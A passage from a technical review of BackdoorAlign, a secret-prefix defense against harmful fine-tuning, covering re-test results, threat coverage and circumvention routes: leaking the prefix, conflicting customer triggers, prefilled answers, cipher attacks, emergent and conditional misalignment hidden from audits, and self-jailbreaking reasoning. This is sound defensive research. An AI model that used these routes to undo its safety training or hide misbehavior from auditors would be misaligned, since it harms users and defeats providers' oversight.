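| SAMSum summaries | 26.33% | 2.00% |

The safety-trained model did far better on Alpaca and the summaries, as predicted. On the hundred harmful examples, earlier safety training made no difference, and ten prefixed examples made the model without that training safer than it was at the start. On the list questions, the model without safety training did much better, which neither the prediction nor the paper explains.

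The first and second rows suggest that a handful of prefixed examples can both preserve refusals and teach them. But the untrained version already avoided unsafe answers to about a third of the questions, and its 52,000 training conversations may have included some polite refusals. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so a single odd figure such as 14.00% or 53.67% may not mean much.

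### Newer models and newer defenses

None of the comparisons found from 2024 to 2026 tested BackdoorAlign on a commercial model, a reasoning model, an open model with more than 8 billion parameters, or any model newer than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024.

Recent work on harmful fine-tuning uses newer models but leaves out BackdoorAlign. *TamperBench* (2026) implemented seven defenses and tested them on models including Qwen3-8B. *Antibody* (2026) compared its method with three earlier defenses and ordinary training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for such comparisons, ran two defenses and ordinary LoRA in its demonstration. One likely reason for the omission is that most of these defenses aim to produce weights that are safe by themselves, while BackdoorAlign's weights are safe only with the prefix in front of each query.

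*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) gives an idea of the difficulties BackdoorAlign would face. It compares a new method with eight others, including plain safety mixing, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain safety mixing weakened quickly as the share of harmful examples in the customer's data rose. The share of unsafe answers was 19.6% when a tenth of the examples were harmful, 50.5% at three tenths and 74.0% when all of them were, close to the 81.0% with no defense.

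The paper's own method kept that share between 8.1% and 8.8% throughout. Before the customer's data arrive, the provider trains a removable LoRA module that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The provider attaches this module during the customer's fine-tuning, so the model has little left to learn from harmful examples, then removes it. A second module, also prepared in advance, then strengthens the model's refusals.

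Like the removable module, BackdoorAlign lets harmful training take effect under a condition that won't hold when the model is used. The module is attached to the weights during fine-tuning and removed before use, so the provider doesn't have to add anything to later queries. Preparing the modules took about thirty minutes on one A100 GPU, and the provider can reuse them for every customer of the same base model. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

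### General ability

Li and Kim's most critical finding about BackdoorAlign is a loss of general ability. The model scored lower on ten of the eleven benchmarks they tested.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | With BackdoorAlign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 71.12 | 63.54 | −7.58 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 24.03 | 18.35 | −5.68 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 80.70 | 77.71 | −2.99 |
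| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 75.44 | 73.29 | −2.15 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 45.31 | 43.36 | −1.95 |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 66.38 | 64.72 | −1.66 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 43.80 | 42.20 | −1.60 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 74.41 | 73.74 | −0.67 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 44.37 | 44.03 | −0.34 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 76.71 | 77.09 | +0.38 |
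| MT-Bench (of 10) | Open-ended chat | 6.32 | 6.27 | −0.05 |

The drop on GSM8K, from 317 to 242 correct answers out of 1,319, is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The percentage drop on RTE is larger but less certain, because it is a difference of 21 answers on a test with only 277 questions.

It is unclear whether BackdoorAlign caused the losses, because Li and Kim's appendix doesn't say which baseline they used. They describe the comparison as before and after "secret alignment", their term for training in a hidden trigger. The "before" model could be the original Llama-2-7B-Chat or the model after training on the hundred harmful examples without the safety examples. Only a comparison with the second would isolate the effect of the defense.

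The MT-Bench score suggests that the baseline was the original model. The baseline scored 6.32, and *Safe LoRA* measured 6.31 for the untouched chat model but 4.3 after full fine-tuning on harmful data. This evidence is weak, however, because Li and Kim report the same 6.32 for the baseline in their fingerprinting test, which used a different model and had different baseline scores on the other ten benchmarks.

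If the baseline was the original model, the gap combines the effects of the harmful data and the defense. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately and traced nearly all the loss to the harmful data, so most of the 1.95 points lost on MMLU in the re-test could also come from that data. No similar breakdown exists for GSM8K or RTE, where the losses were largest.

The other complication is that Li and Kim ran all eleven benchmarks without the prefix. This makes sense for fingerprinting, where ordinary users never type the secret string. In BackdoorAlign, however, the provider puts the prefix before every query, so customers would never use the model under the conditions tested. The scores therefore can't show whether the prefix harms performance at inference, for example by causing excessive refusals. They could still show a side effect of training on the prefixed examples, if the baseline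 had gone through the same training without them.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues used a control of that kind in a project they describe on the online forum LessWrong. They trained a few hundred models with triggers that made them behave badly, and compared them with models given clean fine-tuning. Accuracy on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC mostly stayed close to the control's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it ranged from about 7.5 points below the control's to 10 points above. Their triggers had the opposite purpose to BackdoorAlign's, but the results show that training in a trigger needn't reduce general ability much, and that the effect can vary a lot between benchmarks.

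The papers that used BackdoorAlign as a baseline also compared it with undefended models trained on the same customer data. In *Safe LoRA*, the word overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries changed by less than one percentage point on each of the three models. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested eight versions of the model, which differed in how much safety data they had seen and how closely it resembled the customer's. With BackdoorAlign, their MT-Bench scores after Alpaca training changed by between −0.80 and +0.70, averaging −0.18. Their summary scores rose slightly on average. These comparisons suggest that BackdoorAlign slightly reduces task performance, though neither paper tested math, which showed one of the two largest losses in the re-test.

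### Breadth of behavior and complexity of decision

Li and Kim attribute the differences between the three methods to two properties of the triggered behavior. The first, behavior density, is whether the trigger calls up one particular output, such as the fingerprint phrase (a sparse method), or a whole class of outputs, such as refusals or medical answers (a clustered method). The second, decision complexity, is the number of judgments the model has to make before it can respond correctly.

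| Method | Behavior | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | One fixed phrase | None, the model only recalls a memorized pair |
| BackdoorAlign | Safe answers of many kinds | One: is the trigger present? |
| SudoLM | All answers on a restricted subject | Two: is the question restricted, and is the key present? |

Li and Kim expect clustered methods to reduce general ability more and to wear off more easily in later training, because a broad class of outputs overlaps with what the model says in ordinary use. They expect extra decisions to make a method easier to bypass, because the model has to infer the boundary between the cases from examples. They also expect sparse, simple methods to be durable but prone to misfire on prompts that resemble the trigger.

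For BackdoorAlign, this predicts some loss of ability, some fading under further training, and vulnerability to attack. The re-test found signs of all three, but the evidence for lost ability depends on the uncertain baseline, and the fading was slight in a test that repeated the safety examples. The evidence for vulnerability is stronger, since Li and Kim raised the ASR from 5.5% to about 19% by training in a conflicting trigger.

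The account also implies that safety examples must cover many kinds of harm, because the model has to learn a whole region of safe behavior from them. This agrees with the original comparison of methods for choosing the eleven questions, in which the ASR varied severalfold between methods.

The scheme is harder to apply than it looks. BackdoorAlign's model has to answer harmless questions normally when the prefix is present, so it must judge whether a question is harmful as well as whether the prefix is there. SudoLM also requires two decisions, so a better explanation for the difference between the two schemes may be that Llama-2-7B-Chat could already recognize harmful questions, while SudoLM had to teach its model which questions were restricted.

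With only three methods, the data also can't show which of the two properties matters, because the only sparse method is the only one without a decision. Li and Kim's classification is not entirely consistent either. One table in the paper labels BackdoorAlign multi-level and SudoLM single-level, the reverse of the text. The same table marks BackdoorAlign as a success on effectiveness and persistence and a failure on harmlessness and reliability. Li and Kim's conference slides, however, describe it as strong on harmlessness and reliability but only moderate on effectiveness and persistence.

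### The dispute over "positive backdoors"

Some researchers call methods like these "positive backdoors", a term Li and Kim want the field to drop. They argue that it suggests a method is safe because its developer means well, even though attackers use the same mechanism. Whether such a method protects anything depends on how robust the link between trigger and behavior is. They propose "secret alignment" as a neutral name, and say that any such protection should count as insecure until its developers have tested it on all six of Li and Kim's properties, which include durability and resistance to attack, and specified what kind of attacker they assume.

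Li and Kim answer three alternative views. The first is that backdoors are inherently malicious, and that respectable uses will make attacks easier to develop and excuse. Li and Kim reply that a neutral description is better for security because it lets researchers state threats and measure properties. The second is that cryptography and controls in the system around the model are preferable because they can give stronger guarantees. Li and Kim don't dispute this, but they expect companies to adopt triggers anyway because they are cheap and easy to add, and they want the evidence to match the claims. The third is that good benchmark results are enough. They respond that a trigger can pass a narrow test and then fail when the inputs change, training continues or someone attacks it.

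Their results support the demand for testing. The fingerprints misfired far more often than the original paper reported, and SudoLM lost much of its accuracy after routine fine-tuning. BackdoorAlign failed against a conflicting trigger, an attack that Wang and colleagues had not tried. A few such failures are enough to justify a rule about who has to provide the evidence.

The criticism that earlier papers overstated their results applies much less to BackdoorAlign. Li and Kim reproduced its safety gains, extended them to another set of questions and a newer model, and found that they faded only slightly after more training. Their evidence that BackdoorAlign harms a model's general ability is inconclusive. They also criticize it for not stopping jailbreak prompts, though they acknowledge that it wasn't designed to.

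Li and Kim treat the three methods as one mechanism, but the methods differ in who has to learn the secret. A SudoLM user has to know the key and type it, and a fingerprint's owner has to reveal a string to prove a claim, after which it is no longer secret. BackdoorAlign's provider never has to disclose its prefix. A failure of secrecy in the first two is therefore weak evidence about BackdoorAlign.

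The proposed name also has a drawback. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a model does what people want, so a customer who hears that a model has "secret alignment" might be as reassured as one who hears about a positive backdoor, and would know less about how it works. Wang and colleagues used both words in the name of their method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, which at least makes clear that there is a trigger.

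## Which threats the defense covers

Wang and colleagues designed BackdoorAlign for provider-run fine-tuning. The cases below also assume that the customer doesn't know about the defense, since a customer who does can target the prefix directly.

Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security groups attackers by whether they can access the training data, the model's weights, the adapters (small add-on weights) that people share online, or a provider's fine-tuning API. BackdoorAlign defends against the last group and against anyone who slips harmful examples into data that passes through such an API. In the survey's experiments, defenses for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another, so there is little reason to assume that BackdoorAlign works outside the cases researchers have tested.

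| Threat | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in an upload | Covered | Refusals learned with the prefix survive the harmful training |
| Data that gives the model an obedient identity | Covered | The same, and the provider doesn't have to recognize the attack |
| Refusals lost by accident | Partly covered | Good results on ordinary tasks, poor ones on some uniform data |
| Open, exported or stolen weights | Outside the design | Nobody has to add the prefix |
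| Queries that skip the provider's prompt assembly | Outside the design | The prefix never reaches the model |
| Jailbreak prompts | Outside the design | The safety examples contain only direct requests |
| Harms missing from the safety examples | Doubtful | No test left out a category on purpose |
| Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Doubtful | The bad answers follow innocent questions |
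| Reinforcement fine-tuning and reasoning models | Untested | The objective assumes finished, written answers |
| Tool-using agents and long conversations | Untested | The safety tests used single questions |

### Uploads through a provider's service

The evidence that the defense works is strongest for harmful examples uploaded through an API. Li and Kim reproduced the original result in that setting and extended it to a newer model.

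The only evidence on identity-shifting data comes from the original paper. The defense has an advantage over filtering here because it treats every upload alike and doesn't have to detect anything suspicious in conversations that look harmless.

The evidence is less clear on whether the defense prevents harmless training data from accidentally weakening a model's safety. Protected models refused harmful requests reliably after Wang and colleagues trained them on summaries or database queries. But *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that, even with the defense, more than half of answers were unsafe after training on a hundred harmless list-style questions. A provider therefore can't skip the safety check on a job just because the customer is honest and the safety examples are included.

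### Queries without the prefix

The defense doesn't cover someone who downloads an open model and trains it, because no provider is there to add the safety examples. If a protected model is exported or stolen, whoever receives it probably doesn't know the prefix and doesn't have to use it. Judging by Wang and colleagues' test without the prefix, an exported model keeps roughly the protection that a few plain refusals would have given it. A provider that lets customers download weights would do better to add many plain refusals, since those work whatever text comes before the question.

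Giving out the prefix with the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the recipient can leave it out or train the model further. In their *Backdoor4Good* benchmark, Li and colleagues trained triggers for useful behavior into four open models, then fine-tuned the models again. The triggers mostly survived training on Dolly's general instructions but sometimes weakened after training on code. In some models, the trigger for refusals was more fragile than the others. Li and colleagues conclude that such triggers suit services that keep control of the system prompt.

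A hosted model can also run without its prefix. The provider inserts the prefix when its chat service combines the system prompt and the conversation into the model's input. A batch-processing service, an internal testing tool or a partner company that runs the model on its own cloud may build the input with different software. If that software leaves the prefix out, nobody is likely to notice, because the customer's data never contained the prefix and the model does the customer's task well without it.

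### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt gets a harmful answer through its wording, for example by hiding the request in a story, without changing the model's weights. Li and Kim point out that BackdoorAlign isn't designed to stop such prompts, so the fine-tuned model inherits whatever weaknesses its base model had. This is because the safety examples pair direct questions with refusals, and can at most restore the refusals that the original model had.

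The protected model could also be easier to jailbreak than the original. Fine-tuning has trained it to comply with harmful requests, and only the prefix and a few safety examples suppress that behavior. Comparing the two models on jailbreak prompts would show whether this matters, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim report such a comparison.

Li and Kim ran such a test on SudoLM. In its medical version, direct questions without the key got past the refusal 0.27% of the time, and jailbreak prompts did so 45.73% of the time. BackdoorAlign may hold up better, because its model could already recognize harmful questions before fine-tuning. Still, the result shows that a low failure rate on direct questions is weak evidence of a low failure rate on disguised ones.

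### Harms missing from the safety examples

A real customer's users may ask about something outside the eleven categories that the safety examples cover, such as a danger specific to one industry. Protection dropped when Wang and colleagues chose questions at random, which suggests that gaps in coverage weaken the defense. However, Li and Kim's good result on AdvBench suggests that refusals spread to other openly harmful requests. A cleaner test would be to train on ten categories and measure refusals only on the eleventh.

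The defense may also not work across languages. The safety examples printed in Wang and colleagues' paper are in English. Earlier research had reported that in larger models, backdoors trained in one language carried over almost perfectly to others, but Li and colleagues' survey found no transfer in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. If refusals also fail to transfer in small models, a provider that fine-tunes such models for customers in several countries would need safety examples in each language.

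### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment, which can follow training on insecure code or other narrow kinds of bad answers, often appears in replies to innocent questions. For example, when a user says they are bored or asks how to make money quickly, the model may suggest something dangerous or illegal. Refusing would be the wrong response to most of these questions, so examples of refusals don't show the model how to answer them.

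In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether refusal training affects emergent misalignment. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car repair, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Since full refusal training made no clear difference, BackdoorAlign's eleven refusal examples probably won't prevent this kind of misalignment either.

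Adding other kinds of good data looks more promising. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that a provider could run during fine-tuning. Their best method takes harmless questions with good answers from a public dataset and scores each answer by how much less probability deliberately misaligned models assign to it than an aligned model does. The provider adds the highest-scoring examples to the customer's data, about 270 (5%) in this study.

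Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models rarely refuse. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that these refusals made the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions less coherent, so they removed them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Narrow training data | General questions, no defense | Selected examples, refusals kept | Selected examples, refusals removed | Questions like the training data, no defense | Same questions, refusals removed |
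|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.39% | 0.30% | 51.60% | 52.80% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.29% | 2.41% | 0.79% | 22.73% | 21.73% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75% | 3.38% | 1.48% | 51.73% | 52.35% |
| Bad security advice | 26.25% | 2.85% | 1.26% | 16.83% | 18.23% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference on code is negligible. Still, ordinary good answers seem to protect against broad misalignment at least as well as a mixture that includes refusals. The model kept giving bad answers in the domain it was trained on, as the last two columns show. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because a defense shouldn't stop a customer's model from learning its task. However, the defense doesn't make such a model any safer for a patient who asks it for medical advice.

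A provider could combine the two ideas by putting the hidden prefix on ordinary good answers as well as on refusals. None of these papers tried this, and it probably wouldn't remove the narrow bad behavior. With the prefix in place, Wang and colleagues' protected model still wrote database queries nearly as well as an unprotected one. If the prefix doesn't interfere with a skill the customer taught, it is unlikely to interfere with insecure code taught the same way.

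Adding good data can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

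Repairing the model afterwards may have the same weakness. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment on their questions with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, and found that code-like prompts could still bring out the misalignment.

This matters for BackdoorAlign because a live query usually contains the customer's system prompt, which is likely to resemble the customer's training data. An audit that uses the prefix with generic questions could pass a model that misbehaves in the customer's product. Kaczér and colleagues could have missed similar misbehavior, because they tested with the standard questions, with some changes of format, rather than with prompts built to resemble each dataset.

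### Reinforcement fine-tuning and reasoning models

Some providers also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies questions and a grader instead of written answers. The model writes its own answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. BackdoorAlign's objective doesn't apply directly, because its first sum needs the customer's answers. A provider could keep the second sum and replace the first with the expected score:

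$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i, u_i)}\big[R_i(a)\big]\ +\ \lambda \sum_{i=N+1}^{M} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s \| s_i, u_i)$$

*a* is an answer the model generates, $R_i(a)$ is its score, and the second sum is the original safety term with its sign reversed, since the provider now maximizes the total. The original method has no weight to tune, but this one needs λ because scores and log-probabilities are on different scales. If λ is too small, the reward outweighs the refusals, and if it is too large, the model learns the customer's task badly.

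Kaczér and colleagues tried a similar mixture, alternating reinforcement training on grade-school math with supervised training on harmless examples. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 90.7% of test problems correctly with reinforcement training alone, 91.3% with 5% added data and 93.7% with 20%. So adding supervised examples needn't slow learning, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model still refused harmful requests.

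Reinforcement fine-tuning may be harder to defend against than supervised fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement toward harmful goals were more likely to answer harmful questions than models trained on harmful examples, and cites early experiments in which reinforcement readily defeated existing defenses. However, a model's earlier safety training may matter more under reinforcement. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, and a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Supervised fine-tuning had produced no such difference.

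Reasoning models add a complication because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that several open models became more compliant with harmful requests after training on harmless reasoning data. If a user asked such a model for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, it might reason that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the user never said so.

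If BackdoorAlign were applied to a reasoning model, the model's reasoning would come between the prefix and the answer, and could lead it to comply. The original safety examples contain only final answers, so the provider would presumably need examples in which the reasoning also ends in a refusal.

### Agents and long conversations

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending email. The harm may be an action instead of a text answer, and a list of refusal phrases can't detect that. An agent also reads much more text than a chat model, including web pages and files that nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues' safety examples show the model how to refuse a question, but they don't show it how to stop halfway through a task.

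The defense may weaken in long conversations. The safety tests put the harmful question soon after the prefix, but in a long session tens of thousands of tokens may separate the two. The model can still read the prefix, but its influence might fade. Asking the same harmful questions after conversations of increasing length would test this. Many services also drop the oldest text when a conversation outgrows the context window, and the prefix comes first. A provider can prevent that loss by adding the prefix again on every call, after any trimming.

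### What the provider has to guarantee

The protection depends on the provider's software as much as on the model's training, because every call needs the prefix, including each step an agent takes and each retry after an error. The safest arrangement is for the software that runs the model to add the prefix itself and return an error if the prefix is missing.

The provider also needs to record which prefix belongs to each version of each model. Using the wrong prefix would probably be about as bad as using none, since an unfamiliar string gave almost no protection in Wang and colleagues' tests. The record should hold token IDs instead of text, because converting random tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. The provider has to update the record whenever a customer fine-tunes the model again.

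If the provider trains other triggers into the same model, it has to test them together. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues trained four triggers into each model. All four remained nearly intact in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the trigger for refusals still worked, but the one for access control activated much less often.

Because a missing prefix doesn't affect the customer's task, the provider can't rely on complaints to detect it. It could send a few harmful test questions through each live route every day and raise an alarm when the refusal rate falls. Before release, an audit should use the prefix with the customer's own system prompt, to match how the model will run for users. A second audit without the prefix would show how much harm the model could do if the prefix were left out.

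### Whether to tell customers

Wang and colleagues played the provider's part themselves in their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses the method. They name GPT-4 and Gemini only as examples of services where the threat exists. Customers would find it hard to tell whether a provider uses the method, since the provider adds the examples and the prefix out of their sight.

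Providers have good reasons to tell customers about the added safety examples. The examples change a product that customers pay for, and they slightly lowered task scores in Wang and colleagues' tests. A customer who didn't know about them would search their own data for the cause of a small drop in quality or an odd refusal, and the cause wouldn't be there. Some customers also have to document how they trained a model, which they can't do accurately without knowing about all the data.

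Telling customers about the defense would not reveal the prefix, which is the only part that has to stay secret. Knowing that a prefix exists doesn't help a customer guess its 150 random tokens, and the method has been public since 2024. Disclosure would still alert some attackers who hadn't heard of the method, and an attacker doesn't always need the prefix to interfere with the defense. This is a real drawback, but a defense that worked only against customers who had never read about it would be weak anyway.

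A reasonable compromise is for the provider to disclose that it adds safety examples, how many it adds and how they affect quality, but keep the prefix and the examples private. Disclosure would also help with audits. Li and colleagues call for tools that find the triggers in a model and check them against a declared policy. Without a declaration, an auditor who found the provider's hidden prefix could not tell it from an attacker's backdoor.

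## How the defense could be circumvented

In most of these experiments, customers uploaded their data without trying to get around BackdoorAlign. Security researchers give more weight to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how a defense works and plans around it. Wang and colleagues anticipated such attackers when they required a prefix that users couldn't guess, but the main text of their paper doesn't include a test against them. Li and Kim later tested the defense against an adaptive attack.

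A customer who knows about the defense would target its weakest assumption. BackdoorAlign assumes that the prefix stays secret, that it remains the strongest cue in the model's input, and that it always suppresses the harmful behavior left in the weights.

### Guessing the prefix

Each token in a random prefix is one of the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary, so it adds log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, of secrecy. For the whole prefix, that gives

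$$150 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 2{,}245\ \text{bits}$$

Nobody can try every possible key even for 128-bit encryption. A customer would also have trouble testing a guessed prefix by putting it in a query, because the provider already puts the real prefix in front of every query.

The figure is correct only if the provider draws the tokens properly. A random-number generator with a 32-bit seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion different prefixes, however long they are.

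### How the prefix could leak

The prefix is in the model's input for every query, so a user could try to make the model repeat it. In February 2023, users got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to recite its hidden instructions, including its internal code name. A model can copy text from its input even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim report whether a protected model repeats its prefix.

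Because the provider knows the prefix, it can stop exact copying by blocking any reply that contains, say, ten consecutive tokens of it. With random tokens, an accidental match is practically impossible, so the filter would not affect honest customers. It would, however, miss a copy in some altered form.

Software and staff can leak the prefix too. A log might record the model's full input, or a debugging tool might display it to the wrong person. The provider can treat the prefix like a password, limiting who can read it and keeping it out of logs.

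The weights are another possible source of the prefix, since they hold a learned response to it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested whether a model can name a trigger that isn't in its input, to help defenders find triggers planted by attackers. They planted one trigger in each of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scored the models' guesses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the real trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. Adding reversed copies of the training examples, with the answer before the question, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when only the best of 200 guesses counted.

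A model that has learned to produce a behavior when it sees a trigger doesn't automatically learn to identify the trigger from the behavior. Shen and colleagues got much further by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for proposing triggers that worked. The ability to name the trigger appeared abruptly, within a few training steps.

This method would probably not recover BackdoorAlign's prefix as it stands. Part of its reward falls steadily as the trigger grows to a length of 20 and exponentially after that, so a 150-token prefix would receive almost none of that part. The method also needs control over how the model trains, which customers of a supervised fine-tuning service lack. Reinforcement fine-tuning would give customers more of that control, so a provider that sells it should check what customers' graders reward.

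Larger models may be better at this. Shen and colleagues note that reversed examples alone worked in earlier research on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. For now, a model still seems more likely to leak the prefix by copying it from the input.

### What a leaked prefix is good for

A leaked prefix is of little direct use in queries to the same model. The provider always adds the prefix, and repeating it would, if anything, make refusals more likely.

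A customer who learns the hidden prefix can write training data for the next fine-tuning job to weaken the prefix's link with refusals. Li and Kim did not try this on BackdoorAlign, but in their test of model fingerprints, a leaked trigger was enough to erase the fingerprint completely.

The provider can remove most of this risk by generating a new prefix for each job after the customer's data are final. The customer then can't write examples that target the prefix, because it doesn't exist yet. A prefix leaked from an earlier job is useless for the new one, even if the customer got it through another account or bought it. When a customer continues training a protected model, the provider can retire the old prefix and train in a new one with new safety examples.

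Giving each new model a fresh prefix has limits. Random strings may not all work equally well, so the provider has to test each new model with its own prefix. A new prefix also does not protect a model already running with a leaked one. If the deployed model's base model is open, someone who knows the leaked prefix could build a private imitation and practise jailbreak prompts on it. Fresh prefixes also don't help against attacks that don't depend on knowing the prefix.

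### Competing with the prefix

The customer writes most of the training data, so they can try to train the model to comply with harmful requests when it sees a trigger of their own. A live query could then contain both that trigger and the provider's prefix, and the prefix would protect the model only if its effect were stronger.

Li and Kim raised the protected model's attack success rate from 5.5% to 18.76% by training a conflicting trigger into it. A more aggressive version of the attack raised the rate to 26.79%.

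On the usual 275 questions, those rates correspond to about 15, 52 and 74 answers without a refusal phrase, compared with 261 for the undefended model. In the worse case, the defense still prevented about three quarters of these answers that it had prevented before. The ASR doesn't measure how harmful the additional answers were.

The worse figure is close to the 26.18% that Wang and colleagues measured when they left the prefix out at inference. The conflicting trigger may have cancelled the prefix's effect but not the refusals the model had learned to give without it. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different teams and different training runs.

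Li and Kim say that when both triggers are present, the statistically dominant one controls the model's behavior. The outcome is uncertain partly because the safety examples train the model to refuse when it sees the prefix, while the customer's examples train it to comply when it sees the other trigger. If no example contains both, the training data doesn't determine what the model should do when they appear together.

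This suggests a countermeasure that would take little extra work. The provider already copies the customer's system prompt into its safety examples. If it copied the system prompts exactly as they appear in the upload, including any odd text, some safety examples would pair both the prefix and the competing cue with a refusal. Li and Kim did not test this, and it wouldn't help when the cue is outside the system prompt or is a topic or style rather than a fixed piece of text.

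The provider could also add more safety examples or give them more weight. But a customer can respond by adding more of their own data, and the extra refusals would reduce the method's main advantage over plain safety mixing.

### Screening uploads

Checking the data before training would stop the crudest attacks, including the hundred openly harmful examples of the standard test, but such checks catch little when the attacker tries to avoid them. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) rebuilt eight attacks from earlier research and ran the datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of the datasets.

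The tool flagged examples in two of the datasets, but they came from HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers from Nvidia that the attacks used as filler. In one of the two datasets, 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the tool flagged none of them. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage that reflects on death. A provider that rejected every upload with a flagged example would turn away harmless data such as HelpSteer and accept most of the attacks.

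A filter that checks examples one at a time also misses patterns across examples, such as a conflicting trigger. The provider could look for unusual text that recurs throughout an upload. Product codes, templates and company boilerplate recur in honest data too, so this check could flag uploads for closer inspection but couldn't justify rejecting them.

### Behavior that stays in the weights

BackdoorAlign lets the customer's harmful examples take effect and then suppresses the result, as the higher ASR without the prefix showed. Ordinary safety training also leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, but the original Llama-2-7B-Chat tended to refuse requests for it. Fine-tuning weakens that tendency in the protected model, so its safety depends more on the prefix. This concentrates the risk, since a leaked prefix, a stronger cue or a software error that drops the prefix could each expose the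 harmful behavior.

Li and Kim found that supplying the opening words of the protected model's answer raised its attack success rate to 94.55%, about the same as with no defense. Without a figure for the original model under the same conditions, it is unclear how much the harmful fine-tuning contributed. A provider can prevent this by not letting customers write the start of the model's answers.

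Other defenses have a similar problem. According to the original abstract of *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., May 2026), 15 recent defenses obscure or misdirect the path to harmful behavior without removing the behavior. BackdoorAlign is not one of the 15. In the revised abstract, Zloczower and colleagues describe the weakness as protection that nothing enforces once the developer releases the weights.

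BackdoorAlign shares the weakness in the first description, because the behavior is still in the model. The second description fits it less well, because the provider keeps the weights and can enforce the protection on every query. This gives BackdoorAlign an advantage over defenses that must work when someone else has the weights, but only as long as the provider keeps that control.

### Auditing the model before release

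The harmful behavior remains, so the provider needs to test whether a customer can still bring it out. Counting the fine-tuned model's refusals on a standard set of harmful questions misses conditional behavior, such as the backdoor that Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model can also learn to comply with harmful requests only when they are written in a cipher.

The trigger usually appears in the training data, though, which the provider has. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that could read the customer's data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests. It could also adapt a test to what it found, for example by adding a suspicious phrase from the data to each harmful question. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

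The test set had the eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, all on OpenAI models. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the agent flagged adversarial jobs, depending on how often it was allowed to flag harmless ones by mistake.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
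| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, and adapt the benchmark to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, and summarize the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, and run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the full set of tools detected 56.2% of the attacks, while the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4%. The agent detected every type of attack at least some of the time. It worked out two of the ciphers from the training data and then used them to question the model. It detected the attack with 1% adversarial data only when it had summaries of the whole dataset.

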